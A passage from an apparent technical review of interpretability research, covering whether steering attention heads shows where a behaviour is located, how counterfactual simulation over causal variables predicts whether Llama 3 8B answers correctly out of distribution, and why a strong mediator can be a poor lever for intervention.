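Changing a behaviour by intervening on a component is weak evidence that the behaviour was located there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated a well-known experiment that made a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by steering 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, which probes had selected. Applying the original steering vectors to these heads worked far better than applying them to 16 random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

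Wang and Veitch then optimised the intervention for each set of heads they tested. Random heads then often did as well as the selected ones, and nearly as well as fine-tuning the output weights of all the attention layers. Of 24 heads drawn at random and tested individually, 5 matched that performance, and none of those 5 had high probe accuracy. Wang and Veitch selected heads using probes rather than indirect effects, but Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found a similar pattern with three mediation-based rankings. At least one of the three significantly beat the alternative in 94% of comparisons with difference-in-means steering, but in only 44% with ReFT, which trains the intervention.

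In audio generators, the best layers for an intervention also depend on the kind of intervention. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) found that steering activations worked better in only the layers identified by patching than in all layers. Restricting Concept Sliders, a method that modifies weights, to those layers lowered one of its scores by 21–25%.

### Predicting whether an answer is correct

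Mediators can also be useful without any attempt to control the model. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used them to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model is still using its normal procedure:

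1. On ordinary prompts, use distributed alignment search to find the subspace that carries a key variable, such as the position of the repeated name in IOI.
2. Run the new prompt and record its value in that subspace.
3. Insert this value into runs on several ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly.
4. Check how often the output changes as the value should make it change, given the model's answer to the new prompt.

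Frequent agreement suggests that the model used the variable in the usual way, so the method predicts that the model's answer is correct. The table gives each method's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Task and change | Model confidence | Probe on last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
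| Price comparison, different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts about entities, different examples in the prompt | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU questions, added distraction | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter "unlearning" instructions, reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of ten such tests. Some of its advantage may come from the many extra runs it requires rather than from the location. Comparing locations with the same kind of probe is fairer. Averaged over the ten tests, probes scored 0.78 on the causal variables, 0.71 on the last prompt token and 0.68 on activations outside the causal subspace.

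The method needs a good account of how the model solves the task. On ordinary MMLU questions, which cover many subjects, it did slightly worse than the model's own confidence (0.785 against 0.810). The strongest mediator is also not always the best predictor of correctness. Some early-layer variables had large causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not its final answer is right.

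### Why a strong mediator can be a poor lever

An indirect effect depends on how far the input change moves a unit and on how strongly the output responds to that unit, but an intervention can move the unit by any amount. Suppose the output is Y = A + 5B + 3C, and changing the input raises A by 2 and B by 0.1, while C is always 0.

| Unit | Natural indirect effect | Effect of adding 1 |
|---|---|---|
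| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 3 |

A is the strongest mediator, but intervening on B can change the output most, and intervening on C can change it even though C mediates nothing. Difference-in-means steering adds a multiple of each unit's natural change. With a multiple of 3, the effects of steering A, B and C are 6, 1.5 and 0, the same order as their indirect effects. This explains why mediation rankings help that method. A trained intervention's direction and size are learned, so it can work through B or C, and the ranking matters less. Similarly, a weight edit can make one layer's contribution large enough to outweigh those of the other layers.

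Adding 1 to B moves it ten times as far as the input change does, and no input ever moves C. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) argues that steering in general can push activations to values that no input produces, so it may reveal how to control a network without revealing how the network reasons. Counterfactual simulation inserts only values that occurred on real prompts, so it stays much closer to what an indirect effect measures.

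A behaviour can also be hard to change even when it is easy to locate. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied plus and minus sign errors in the mathematics of five language models. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the choice of sign, not its indirect effect, and located the choice mostly in the last quarter of every model. They then subtracted a "sign direction" from the residual stream. In Llama 3.3 70B, this corrected 13 of 14 new errors in which the model had written a minus during integration by parts. In Phi-4 it corrected almost none, because about 15 layers contribute to the sign and the chosen sign leads by a median of 17.8 logits.

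Even in Llama, where the intervention worked, it also reversed correct minus signs, although it left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged. The direction therefore controls which sign the model writes, and using it to fix errors would require already knowing which signs were wrong.
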